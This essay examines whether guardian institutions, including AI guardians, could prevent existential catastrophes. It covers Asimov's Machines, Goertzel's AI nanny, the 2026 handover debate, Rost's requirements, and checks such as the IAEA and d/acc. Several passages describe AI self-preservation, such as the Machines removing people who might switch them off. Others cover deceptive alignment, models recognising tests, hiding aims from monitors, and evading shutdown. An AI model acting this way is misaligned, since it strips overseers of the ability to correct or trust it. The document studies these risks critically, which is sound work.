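Ord hoped to avoid a world government, warning that it might increase existential risk by leading to global totalitarianism or making bad values permanent. He guessed that security would need only the minimum of binding international rules. If Hanson is right, that minimum might be enough for the first stage, security, but not for the second, reflection. People would then have to take an irreversible step, creating a world government, before they could reflect on whether to take such steps.

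Hanson also doubts that the reflection would end. After centuries of discussion in a static society, many people might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going for ever. If twenty groups each had a veto, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to stop, the chance that all would agree would be about 12 per cent. Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, asks why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

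Some participants in an online discussion, *Robin Hanson on the long reflection*, replied that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction. That is probably true, but an endless reflection would also be permanent stagnation, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. Another participant suggested that a long reflection could allow changes that are very hard to undo and forbid only those that are impossible to undo even in principle. Someone replied that almost nothing except extinction is irreversible if people will make any sacrifice to reverse it.

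How much government the reflection would need therefore depends on which changes it forbids. A ban on sending self-copying machines to other stars would affect few people for now, and inspectors could watch for launches. A ban on extending human life beyond 120 years, which one participant gave as an example of an unrealistic rule, would deny people in every country a treatment they badly wanted, for thousands of years. A shorter list of forbidden changes would take less power to enforce, but it would let the world change more while people were still thinking.

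The first two stages may not be separable anyway. EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports the argument that people constantly have to trade safety against keeping their moral options open. For example, a worldwide inspectorate might make everyone safer, but it would also settle who has the final say over the use of force, one of the questions people were supposed to consider later.

In a January 2026 essay for Forethought, MacAskill later proposed a looser goal, "viatopia", an intermediate stage from which society can reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. Viatopia would not require the world to stop changing, so Hanson's objection applies to it less. But people would still need a way to stop anyone from taking permanent control, including whoever they had appointed to keep them safe in the meantime.

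## Would an artificial intelligence make a better guardian?

Many of the ways guardians fail come from being human. They may enjoy power or favour their friends, and they eventually die and have to be replaced. A well-made machine might have no wish to rule, no relatives to enrich and no need for a successor. It could also read every new virology paper much faster than a committee could.

None of these advantages is automatic. A machine without vanity could still seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites a proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, under certain conditions, the best strategies for pursuing a goal tend to gain and keep power. A machine that belongs to no faction may still take orders from one. Its knowledge helps people only if they can tell it apart from errors the machine states confidently.

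### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov imagined a benevolent artificial guardian in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), published five years before *The End of Eternity*. Four enormous computers, the Machines, plan the world's economy, each handling one region. They have ended war and unemployment, and they must never harm humanity or let it come to harm. Then small things start to go wrong. A steel company produces 20,000 tons too much, and a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the politician who runs the world government, asks the Machines why, and they answer that the matter admits of no explanation.

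Byerley suspects the Society for Humanity, a movement against the Machines, of ignoring their instructions to discredit them. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin points out that the Machines already allow for disobedience in their calculations, so their errors must be deliberate. Each error removes some opponent of the Machines from his position and does very little other harm. She thinks the Machines protect themselves because humanity would suffer without them, and keep quiet about it because the truth would hurt people's pride. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful because people can now avoid every conflict.

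Asimov's Machines start as advisers and never seize power, and people can still legally ignore them. They become a guardian institution when their duty to protect humanity leads them to begin removing the people who might have switched them off. Any guardian that judges itself indispensable has the same reason to defeat whatever checks people put on it. Asimov assumes that engineers can build such a duty into a machine, and that the machine will know what is good for humanity.

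### Extrapolated wishes and the AI nanny

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to work out what a superintelligent machine should aim at. As LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains, the machine would predict what people would wish for if they were better informed, thought faster and were closer to the people they hoped to be, and then act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky preferred this to having programmers write their own morality into the machine. For example, if someone reaches for box A because she thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, there is a sense in which she wants box B.

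Yudkowsky saw that the further the machine extrapolated people's wishes, the less people might recognise the result. In the extreme case, they would not understand what they were supposed to have wished for. One safeguard he considered was a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the outcome and veto it but not change it. In a later summary, he recommends the extrapolation scheme only to people extremely confident that they can align an AI (make it reliably pursue the aims they intend) on complicated targets.

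An early response, *SIAI CV critique*, pointed out that if the machine found no reliable common wish, it might decline to create any superintelligent minds, and nothing would then stop someone else from creating one by another method. The critique also objected to Yudkowsky's advice to ignore politics.

The scheme also has a legitimacy problem. People haven't agreed to a contract just because wiser versions of themselves would have signed it. They would have to rely on the machine's account of what their wiser selves wanted, so they would still be taking orders from an expert, even if it presented those orders as their own choices.

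The computer scientist Ben Goertzel wanted something more temporary. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he wondered whether a protective AI might be the best path for humanity, and he developed the idea in a 2012 article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. The Singularity is the point at which machine intelligence rapidly grows far beyond human intelligence. The nanny would be only mildly superhuman, and would either prevent the Singularity for ever or delay it until people understood how to make it go well. According to the Alignment Forum, the nanny would have a worldwide surveillance network and control of humanity's robots.

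Goertzel wanted the nanny to reconsider its interpretation of its goals when people asked it to, and to yield control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. But GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* notes that he also wanted it to prevent any technology that would hinder its work. It could therefore suppress whatever people might need to make it step down. The page also reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a safe superintelligence. If they are right, building a nanny first would save little work. Goertzel accepted that the nanny would be risky but thought it might be a necessary evil.

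### Systems that warn people

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, discuss a more modest kind of protector, which they call an existential safety system. It is a somewhat autonomous unit of people, automated tools or both that exists mainly to protect the public from existential threats. One of their four examples monitors the world's factories for signs that some group could soon build a destructive technology. Another forecasts dangerous inventions, a third looks for catastrophic conflicts developing between states, companies or AI systems, and the fourth helps issue shutdown commands to powerful automated systems that have become a danger to the public.

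The first three only warn people, who then decide what to do, and the fourth acts only on machines. None of them has to be a guardian institution. Critch and Krueger think some government agencies might already qualify as existential safety systems, but they warn that anything able to monitor global safety could do great harm if somebody misused it, by accident or on purpose. A government with no other source of forecasts might treat a warning system's forecasts as orders.

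They expect countries to insist on sharing control of such a system. If the countries cannot agree, it might not be built, just as the atomic authority Baruch proposed was not. People would then have to live with the danger or give up activities that are unsafe without the system.

If a committee oversees the system, a member who suspects that it has the wrong goals may hesitate to propose a shutdown, because if the others vote her down and the system finds out, it might make itself harder to switch off. Critch and Krueger therefore want committees to have privacy from the systems they oversee. They also suggest letting any member of a diverse committee start a shutdown alone. She would then not need the others' votes, but if each of twelve members had an independent 3 per cent chance per year of doing so without good reason, there would be about a 31 per cent chance of at least one needless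 shutdown each year.

Even if an AI reliably did what its controllers intended, the human problem of ambition and faction would remain. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates that if superintelligence of this kind arrives this century, there is about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. The figure is very uncertain because it comes from gut estimates and a simple model built on them. Most of the risk involves a head of government, while the routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent.

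### Can a guardian only block catastrophes?

Yudkowsky's machine would act on everything that people's wishes had in common, and Goertzel also wanted his nanny to help abolish disease and scarcity. A minimal guardian would only block catastrophes, leaving people to run everything else, even if they ran it badly. This would remove many of the objections to rule by machine, provided that the guardian kept to that limit.

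A machine that minimised expected deaths would have a reason to supervise nearly everything people did, because almost anything might contribute to a catastrophe. If a university chemistry course had a one in a billion chance of indirectly leading to the death of everyone alive, it would cause eight deaths on average, and the machine would close it unless it estimated that the course would prevent at least as many. If the machine also counted the 10 quadrillion future people in Cremer and Kemp's example, the average would be ten million deaths.

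People could instead allow an AI guardian to act only when the chance of catastrophe was above one in 10,000, but the AI itself would estimate that chance, and nobody could check a figure so small. Or they could give it a fixed list of acts to prevent, such as making smallpox. Outsiders could easily check whether it acted only against those. But the list could not include a technology nobody had thought of yet, and unforeseen technologies were Bostrom's main reason for wanting general protection.

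Political pressure would widen the mandate too. Rost describes three ways this could happen. If an AI ran the Pandemic Office, legislatures might see how well it handled outbreaks and vote to give it hospitals, then food safety, then farming. Each vote would be democratic, but together they would leave elected governments with little to do. Or the AI might exceed its powers in an emergency, and legislatures might approve this afterwards because it had worked. Finally, even without a vote or an emergency, the AI could find a connection between its task and almost any policy, because pandemics depend on air travel, housing and how people keep chickens.

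Rost thinks good design could reduce these pressures. A constitution could make the mandate hard to extend, lawmakers could write emergency rules in advance, and an independent body could settle disputes about the boundaries. But his example of such a limit at work is not very reassuring. National parliaments in the European Union can object that a proposed law covers something countries should decide for themselves. In 2012, twelve of them objected to a proposed law on collective action by workers, and the European Commission withdrew it. The Commission said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments, not because the parliaments were right. It could have gone ahead despite their objections.

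Limiting a machine's abilities would probably restrain it more reliably than giving it rules about what it may do. A program that only compares DNA orders with a list of dangerous sequences cannot take over hospitals, even if everyone wants it to. This kind of limit can work for many separate narrow tools, but it is much less likely to work for one system with the general intelligence and power to stop threats that nobody has foreseen.

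### The handover debate of 2026

In late 2026 people in the AI industry began to argue openly about handover, the deliberate transfer of governing authority from humans to AI systems. In October the essayist Scott Alexander published a defence of the idea called *Against Against Handover*. Alexander, as summarised in Parekh (2026), *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, distinguishes successionists from handoverists. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humans' expense, and almost everyone who works on AI safety rejects this. Handoverists, whose view Alexander finds plausible, put human interests first but think that AI systems in control might serve those interests best.

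One of his arguments is that the state is a service provider, and people may automate it as they have automated other services. This is convincing for much of what states do, since few pensioners mind whether a person or a program calculates their pension. But customers can leave a service that disappoints them. States also have to choose between people who want different things, and force the losers to accept the result. Automating a pension office only delegates the work, provided parliament can switch the system off. People who automate a government so that nobody can switch it off have alienated their authority in Dahl's sense, even if it provides services well.

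Alexander describes five possible arrangements. One is "Night Watchman", also the philosophical term for a state that only protects people from force, theft and fraud. According to Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, Alexander seems to favour the fifth, "God". Once people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

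Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent. She also finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under an AI ruler, or when most of humanity would get to consent to its rule. Her essay begins with a man who builds AI at a large company and expects a machine to rule humanity permanently. He told her he did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he feared extinction more.

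According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the big AI companies holds some version of this view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside those companies. She had moved to San Francisco only three weeks earlier, so the estimate is an impression rather than a survey result. It also seems to include both people who would welcome a handover and people who, like the man in her essay, are resigned to one.

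On 25 November the dispute reached Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In the Axios report *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, who described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. This is a secondhand account from unnamed sources about unnamed employees, which is a different kind of evidence from Amodei's public statements.

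In February Amodei told the *New York Times* that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Mills also quotes him as saying that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day in a post calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that Axios had confused AI governing society with AI carrying out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

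Commentators disagreed about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Being Against Handoverism* that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it was reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Parekh mentions one of these leaders, the co-founder Tom Brown, who spoke of a "handoff" in a 2025 interview.

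The February remark and the November denial are compatible, because people who let an AI drive keep the right to ban it from the roads. But Amodei's distinction may get harder to maintain as AIs take on larger tasks. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears people will no longer understand finance, politics or science within five to twenty years. They might then still have the legal right to overrule their machines but not know when to use it, as Dahl thought had already happened with nuclear weapons.

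Leaders of rival companies also rejected a handover. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang of Meta said people should not be okay with it. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" for commercial and political positioning without changing what they built. These statements are poor evidence of what the companies will do, because they are all selling systems that do more and more without human help, and a public backlash would hurt them all.

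Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the critics have no workable plan either. In his view, every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI, would be worse than a handover or too unstable to last. Boaz Barak of OpenAI has suggested that people could stay in control by monitoring AI systems and keeping aligned ones ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz praises Barak's post but points out that the plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

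This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects superintelligence soon and promises human control without explaining how. It is a weaker argument for handing over power. People who cannot control a system will not be able to correct its values later, so a handover depends on getting those values right the first time. Abstaining from superintelligence would still require a guardian, since somebody would have to make sure that everyone abstained.

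### Rulers whose reasoning nobody can follow

Rost argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. He calls this assumption cognitive comparability and says it seemed too safe to need stating. Most voters do not know what a central banker knows, but they could learn it or elect someone who employs economists. Both might be impossible with a superintelligent ruler.

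To test the idea, Rost imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution, with a constitution that limits it to a task such as watching for existential risks. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and must renew its mandate at regular intervals. He also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. Formally, this AI is not a guardian institution, because people can remove it. But Rost argues that the gap in ability would gradually make their powers over it meaningless.

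He judges the arrangement by six requirements.

| Requirement | What it demands | What a solution would take |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | New political theory |
| Accountability | It explains itself, answers questions and faces consequences | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Technical progress, though this is disputed |
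| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what it does | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Everything else keeps working if it fails | Better institutions |

In discussing legitimacy, Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw all of it. American judges have used a program called COMPAS to help predict which offenders will commit more crimes. Its developer claimed its workings as a trade secret and kept them hidden, and in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using it if they received warnings about its limits. Disclosing the workings would solve that problem, but disclosure would not help with a machine whose advantage comes from thinking in ways that no human can.

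This may be too pessimistic, because people can often check an answer they could never have found. A simple program can verify a proof that no mathematician understands as a whole, and a laboratory can test a vaccine without knowing how anyone thought of it. But people have no similar way to check a claim that a certain experiment has a one in 10,000 chance of ending civilisation, and a guardian would most often need them to accept claims of this kind.

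Joseph Raz's account of authority lets people judge an authority by its record without following its reasoning. Rost considers this the most promising way around the difficulty, and suggests confining an AI to areas where people can assess the results. But preventing rare catastrophes is one of the worst areas for this, because fifty years without one look much the same under a good guardian and a useless one. A superintelligent system might also be able to influence the statistics people use to judge it.

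Rost's most original argument is that every check on a superintelligent AI depends on whether the overseers can tell good work from bad. A central bank, by contrast, can be secretive and still have to answer to a legislature that can replace its governor, so one weak check need not weaken the others. Three checks that each catch 80 per cent of serious errors will together miss less than 1 per cent if they fail independently, but 20 per cent if they rely on the same judgement and fail on the same cases.

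Adding a second AI to watch the first would help only if the two did not share flaws. Rost thinks several systems with different aims might check each other, though his analysis covers only a single system. People would have the same difficulty judging which system was right when two disagreed.

Dahl thought no human being could know enough about every field to rule well. If a machine could, his objection would lose much of its force, as Rost says, and the case against guardians would have to rest on the right to rule. Greater knowledge would not settle how many deaths from ordinary flu to accept in exchange for a lower risk of pandemics. Nor would it answer Pettit's complaint about the kindly master, which applies equally to a kindly machine.

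Rost anticipates the criticism that he has rigged the test by taking his requirements from democratic theory. He replies that the same requirements give mixed results for real institutions: central banks do fairly well on accountability, while emergency powers strain corrigibility. This shows that the requirements can distinguish between institutions, but not that everyone has to accept them. Someone who cares only about survival could reject legitimacy and non-domination as luxuries, but would still need the machine to work and therefore need some way to find out if it didn't.

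### Secrets and successors

An AI guardian would keep secrets more easily than a human one. Among hundreds of human members, somebody would probably talk eventually, but copies of one AI system might never do so. People might also know that a guardian exists without knowing that it has begun to steer them, as with Asimov's Machines.

The advantage of not ageing is also less clear than it seems. In the earlier example, human guardians who chose their own successors had only a 35 per cent chance of still being good after ten successions. An AI that never needed a successor would face the risk of a bad choice only once, at the start. If it had an 80 per cent chance of being good and never changed, it would do far better. But voters who could remove bad leaders had good ones about 83 per cent of the time, whereas the AI would have a 20 per cent chance of being bad permanently.

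A working off switch would change this, and Rost considers why a system clever enough to get round the switch might still leave it alone. The system might value being correctable, but building in that value reliably is the original problem. Engineers might devise a constraint that holds however intelligent the system is, but nobody has shown how to do that for superintelligence. If the system were too weak to resist, it would not be the powerful guardian its supporters wanted. Rost also leaves open the possibility that a system would work out for itself that it governs better when people trust it, though it might later reach the opposite conclusion.

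### Could anyone check its character first?

People who gave power to an AI they could not correct would need to be very sure of its character beforehand. In some respects a machine is easier to vet than a person, because engineers can put the same system through thousands of simulated emergencies and look inside it as it works. Marcus Aurelius could not test Commodus this way before making him emperor.

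But some AI models can detect when they are being tested. The reasoning they generate before acting sometimes includes remarks that a scenario looks artificial or that somebody is probably evaluating them.

Rost cites work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to have the right goals during evaluation but pursues different ones once people are using it. A model that could recognise tests could do this more easily. It might also learn to keep its aims out of any reasoning that monitors could read.

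Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of a model's aims when the model recognises the tests. This is why Rahman's restaurant owner has to keep her tests secret from the man who checks the till. Recognising a test does not show that a model has bad aims, however, since a driver who is careful with an examiner in the car may be just as careful alone.

Suppose a system with bad aims recognised 95 per cent of tests and misbehaved in the rest. A hundred independent tests would have more than a 99 per cent chance of exposing it. But a more patient system would behave well whenever a test was possible, including in ordinary use. No number of tests would distinguish it from a good system until it had real power that nobody could take back. Engineers can simulate giving it such power, but the system might recognise the simulation.

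Looking inside the system could get round this problem, because a bad aim might be visible even when the system's behaviour was perfect. Rost notes that researchers can now identify individual features in large commercial models, but that this does not explain the models' decisions. Better methods may come. Until they do, people could reasonably trust an AI system with tasks that they can take back, and watch how it does them. But that trust would not justify giving it a power they could never recover, because the first real test of its character would come after they had done so.

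## How can catastrophes be prevented without an unaccountable guardian?

People can give a body great power and still be able to correct it. They can limit its task, set an end date for its powers, or divide its work among several bodies. They can also spread protection so widely that they need less central power, or let ordinary citizens decide how much risk to accept.

A version of Bostrom's easy nuclear weapons scenario is a demanding test of these designs. Suppose that one person in a million, about 8,000 people worldwide, is willing and able to destroy a city, and that police have only a few hours between the first sign of an attack and the explosion.

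### A narrow task with a measurable goal

Paul Tucker, a former central banker, has drawn up detailed rules for delegating power to officials whom voters cannot remove directly. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) says that expertise is not a good enough reason to make such officials independent. Experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians, he explains in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, published in The Regulatory Review. A better reason, as with central banks, is that politicians may be tempted to abandon a goal the public supports, whereas officials can stake their reputations on achieving it. Politicians face the same temptation to abandon disaster prevention after many quiet years.

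Tucker sets strict conditions for delegating power to an agency, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints. A legislature should delegate only after wide public debate, and only if it can specify the goal and monitor the results. The public's preferences must be reasonably stable, and experts outside the agency must be able to judge its work. The agency must not make big choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses, and its work must not materially shift political power. A committee of equals serving long, staggered terms should run it, and no single politician should be able to fill the committee with allies.

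The synthetic DNA office described earlier could meet these conditions. A legislature might require it to catch 99.9 per cent of test orders for listed pathogens and to delay no more than 1 per cent of legitimate orders. The legislature itself would decide which research is worth the risk. A world authority with a mandate to stop "any threat to humanity" would meet almost none of the conditions, and no world legislature exists to monitor it.

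The main weakness is that success at preventing disasters is hard to measure. Tucker sees the same problem in banking supervision. Supervisors say they cannot publish what they know about a bank's condition, so legislators cannot judge their work until a bank fails. He calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it is incompatible with democratic values. He proposes that politicians decide how severe a shock the financial system must withstand. A legislature could similarly require a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses to keep them contained through a two-day power cut, and inspectors could test whether it can. Such tests measure preparation for known dangers but could miss one that nobody had foreseen.

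Tucker also requires legislators to settle in advance what happens if a disaster takes an agency to the limit of its powers. Only elected politicians may extend those powers, and the agency should draw up contingency plans for using the ones it already has. If an attack came with only a few hours' warning, the agency would have no time to ask for more powers, so its plans would already have to cover such an attack.

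### Powers that expire

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after perhaps 20 years unless people reauthorise them. Because advanced AI might bring decades of change in a few years, he also suggests that laws could expire after a set amount of computation rather than a set number of years. He thinks temporary rules make most sense where nobody yet knows the right answer, such as what rights AI systems should have. The case for expiry is strong if the danger is brief, as the comparison of permanent and temporary guardians showed.

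Sunset clauses often fail to end the powers they cover. In November 1974, days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It let the police hold suspects for up to a week without charge, and was due to lapse after six months. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until it passed a permanent law in 2000. Few politicians want to vote against such a power and then take the blame for the next attack.

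Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a more encouraging example. Under its interim agreement of 1964, the United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, although important decisions needed more than that. In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969, and the agreement that took effect in 1973 limited each member to 40 per cent of the votes. The United States had good reason to keep its promise, because a global network needed other countries' ground stations and telephone calls.

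MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, consider a case where that kind of leverage might disappear. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly led to superintelligence, the first project to build AGI might be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army and disarm its rivals. It could then become a world government that no one had chosen. They argue that this possibility makes it more desirable for a coalition of democracies to run the project, under interim terms that the members must renegotiate after a fixed number of years, though they do not claim that this would be best all things considered.

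The note illustrates the value of a coalition with a simple calculation. If each country's leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to make the project autocratic, and four leaders would have to agree, the chance that all four do is 0.2^4, or 0.16 per cent. But this assumes that the four decide independently. If there were a 5 per cent chance that a war or a shared ideology would make all four want autocracy, the risk would be at least 5 per cent. A reader of the note raised a similar worry and recommended designing global institutions to survive several simultaneous failures.

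An expiry date would not by itself make such a project give up power. MacAskill and Hadshar say that the project might hand power back to others, but "that would be the project's choice." Other countries would have some leverage early on, since the most advanced chips depend on factories and equipment in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, but they would lose that leverage once the project had its own automated factories. The difficulty is plainer in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, where MacAskill's preferred project would have a monopoly on developing AGI. The project would avoid locking in major decisions where possible, but its monopoly would make it hard to remove from power.

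An expiry date is more convincing if the body's power physically depends on renewal. Britain does something like this with its army. Since 1689 the Crown has needed Parliament's consent to keep an army in peacetime, and the law that lets commanders punish disobedience lapses unless Parliament keeps renewing it.

Robot soldiers would not need that kind of discipline, but computer chips could have a similar limit. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes that industrial AI chips should stop working unless three major international bodies all sign a new permission every week. He meant this as a way to cut the world's AI computing by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. The same lock could enforce the end of a guardian's mandate. The signatures would cover every chip at once, so nobody could authorise only their own.

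Such a lock could also fail by accident. If each body had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing to sign in any week, the chance of an unplanned shutdown would be about 14 per cent a year. A guardian that controlled the chip factories could also make chips without the lock.

### Inspectors, judges and enforcers

The arrangements for controlling nuclear weapons divide the work of a guardian among several bodies. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether states are using nuclear material as they have declared. The agency's 35-state board decides whether a state has broken its agreement and can report it to the United Nations Security Council. Only the Council can authorise force or order every state to impose sanctions, so an inspector who invented a violation could not punish anyone for it.

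*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes similar tasks for AI, including setting safety standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. It cites the IAEA as one model, but warns that AI may change too quickly for an international body's standards to keep up.

The IAEA has been good at checking a state's claims when that state wanted to be believed. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, took them apart and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors compared its production records with the uranium it still had, visited the former weapons sites and found no sign that it was hiding any uranium.

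In Iraq, the inspectors' success depended heavily on their powers. Before 1991 they visited only the sites that Iraq had declared and missed a secret bomb project. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council let them go anywhere, and they dismantled the project. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived it. He was right, but the United States and Britain invaded anyway, so even accurate findings may not sway governments with the military power to ignore them.

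IAEA inspectors detected a problem with North Korea's nuclear programme, but the Security Council failed to stop the programme. In 1992 the inspectors found that the country's plutonium did not match its declaration. North Korea refused a special inspection, and in 1993 the IAEA's board reported it to the Council, where China, which has a veto, opposed sanctions. The Council did not impose sanctions over the programme until 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

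Iran has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran has also not let the IAEA inspect an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

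Iran says talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while it faces military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). This may be an excuse, but the threat is real. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began in February 2026. Two states used force without the Security Council's approval, and the inspectors lost their access. A state has less reason to admit inspectors if it expects to be bombed whatever they find.

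Some organisations avoid a single veto by leaving enforcement to many others. Ho and colleagues mention the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. When it lists a country as high-risk, banks elsewhere check that country's customers more closely or stop dealing with them. This pressures countries that need foreign banks, but it has not made North Korea comply.

### Protection spread across many hands

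The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage fisheries, forests and irrigation canals without a central ruler. She favoured polycentric governance, in which many bodies of different sizes make their own decisions and deal with each other as needed.

One of her examples is Alanya, a Turkish port where about a hundred fishers used to fight over the best spots. They agreed on a list of fishing sites and drew lots for starting places each September. Every boat then moved one site along each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers hardly needed inspectors, because anyone who took someone else's place would soon meet the person whose turn it was. This addresses the problem of who watches the guards, because the fishers who watch for cheating are the ones who would lose from it.

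Polycentric systems can also improve, because a town or country can copy a neighbour's better rule. The arrangements Ostrom studied, such as fisheries, could survive some cheating, and many of them gave a first offender only a small fine. But the world may not recover if one laboratory releases a lethal enough virus.

Buterin wants to make such an attack less damaging. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. He calls this programme d/acc, where the d stands for "defensive", "decentralized" and "democratic", among other things, and acc for "acceleration". He imagines an outbreak in 2042 in which air filters are everywhere, pocket testers can detect the new virus in a single breath, and any modern medical facility can make the vaccine.

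These defences can work even if many people ignore them. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and air filters halve that to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people then take precautions that cut the infections they cause by two-thirds, the average falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. Nobody has to find the attacker or force the other 40 per cent to cooperate.

Buterin also argues that central institutions are often a source of danger. He notes that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 was airborne, and that government-funded research may have started the pandemic, though scientists still dispute this. In his view, when attack is easier than defence, somebody is more likely to pose as the world's protector and stay in power permanently. Better defences would therefore reduce the danger and weaken the case for a guardian.

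The objection he finds most compelling is that there may not be enough time. Some AI safety researchers told him that AGI might be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that, while filters and vaccine equipment could take decades to spread. He replies that governments could make people legally liable for harm done with AI, including the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. If that were not enough, he would add the chip lock. But the lock would let three international bodies switch off most of the world's AI, so even a programme designed to avoid central power may need some of it in an emergency.

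In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (November 2026) applies his suspicion of protectors to AI companies by criticising Plan C, a strategy that Scott Alexander wants to keep available. Under Plan C, the companies most concerned with safety would build the most powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, pause at the point of greatest danger, make the system safe, and release it just before less careful companies caught up.

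Buterin objects that any group that trusts itself could reason in the same way. He borrows Alexander's own distinction between debate, which favours whoever is right, and violence, which works equally well for good and bad people. Getting to superintelligence first, like violence, works equally well for both. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he expects that if several laboratories adopted Plan C, they would race each other while all claiming to protect the public.

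*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments. His second choice is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they might fail to agree on one. Alexander and Pace therefore differ mainly over what to do if a general pause is impossible.

Buterin would spread defensive AI tools widely. He would also divide a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, between countries so that no organisation holds them all. This would make it harder for one group to take control. But he also sympathises with laboratories that publish their weights, and tools that help millions of people defend themselves may help a few of them attack. His criticism of self-appointed guardians is a good reason not to trust them, but it does not show that spreading the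 technology would be safer.

### Letting citizens set the acceptable risk

Experts have no special authority to decide how much risk is worth taking, and elected politicians may avoid the question. In *Democracy and its critics*, Dahl suggested involving the public through a "minipopulus" of about a thousand randomly chosen citizens, who would study one issue for perhaps a year and then announce their choice.

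South Korea tried a shorter version in 2017, when its government had to decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors that President Moon Jae-in had campaigned against. A group of 471 citizens with no career at stake studied the arguments for about a month, ending with a three-day meeting. About 60 per cent voted to finish the reactors, but about 53 per cent said that the country should rely less on nuclear power in future. The government accepted both conclusions.

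An assembly could set a rule for dangerous flu research, for example that an experiment may go ahead only if it is expected to save at least ten times as many people as it kills. Virologists and forecasters would estimate both numbers. This leaves the value judgement to the public, but it does not help when the experts disagree about the estimates.

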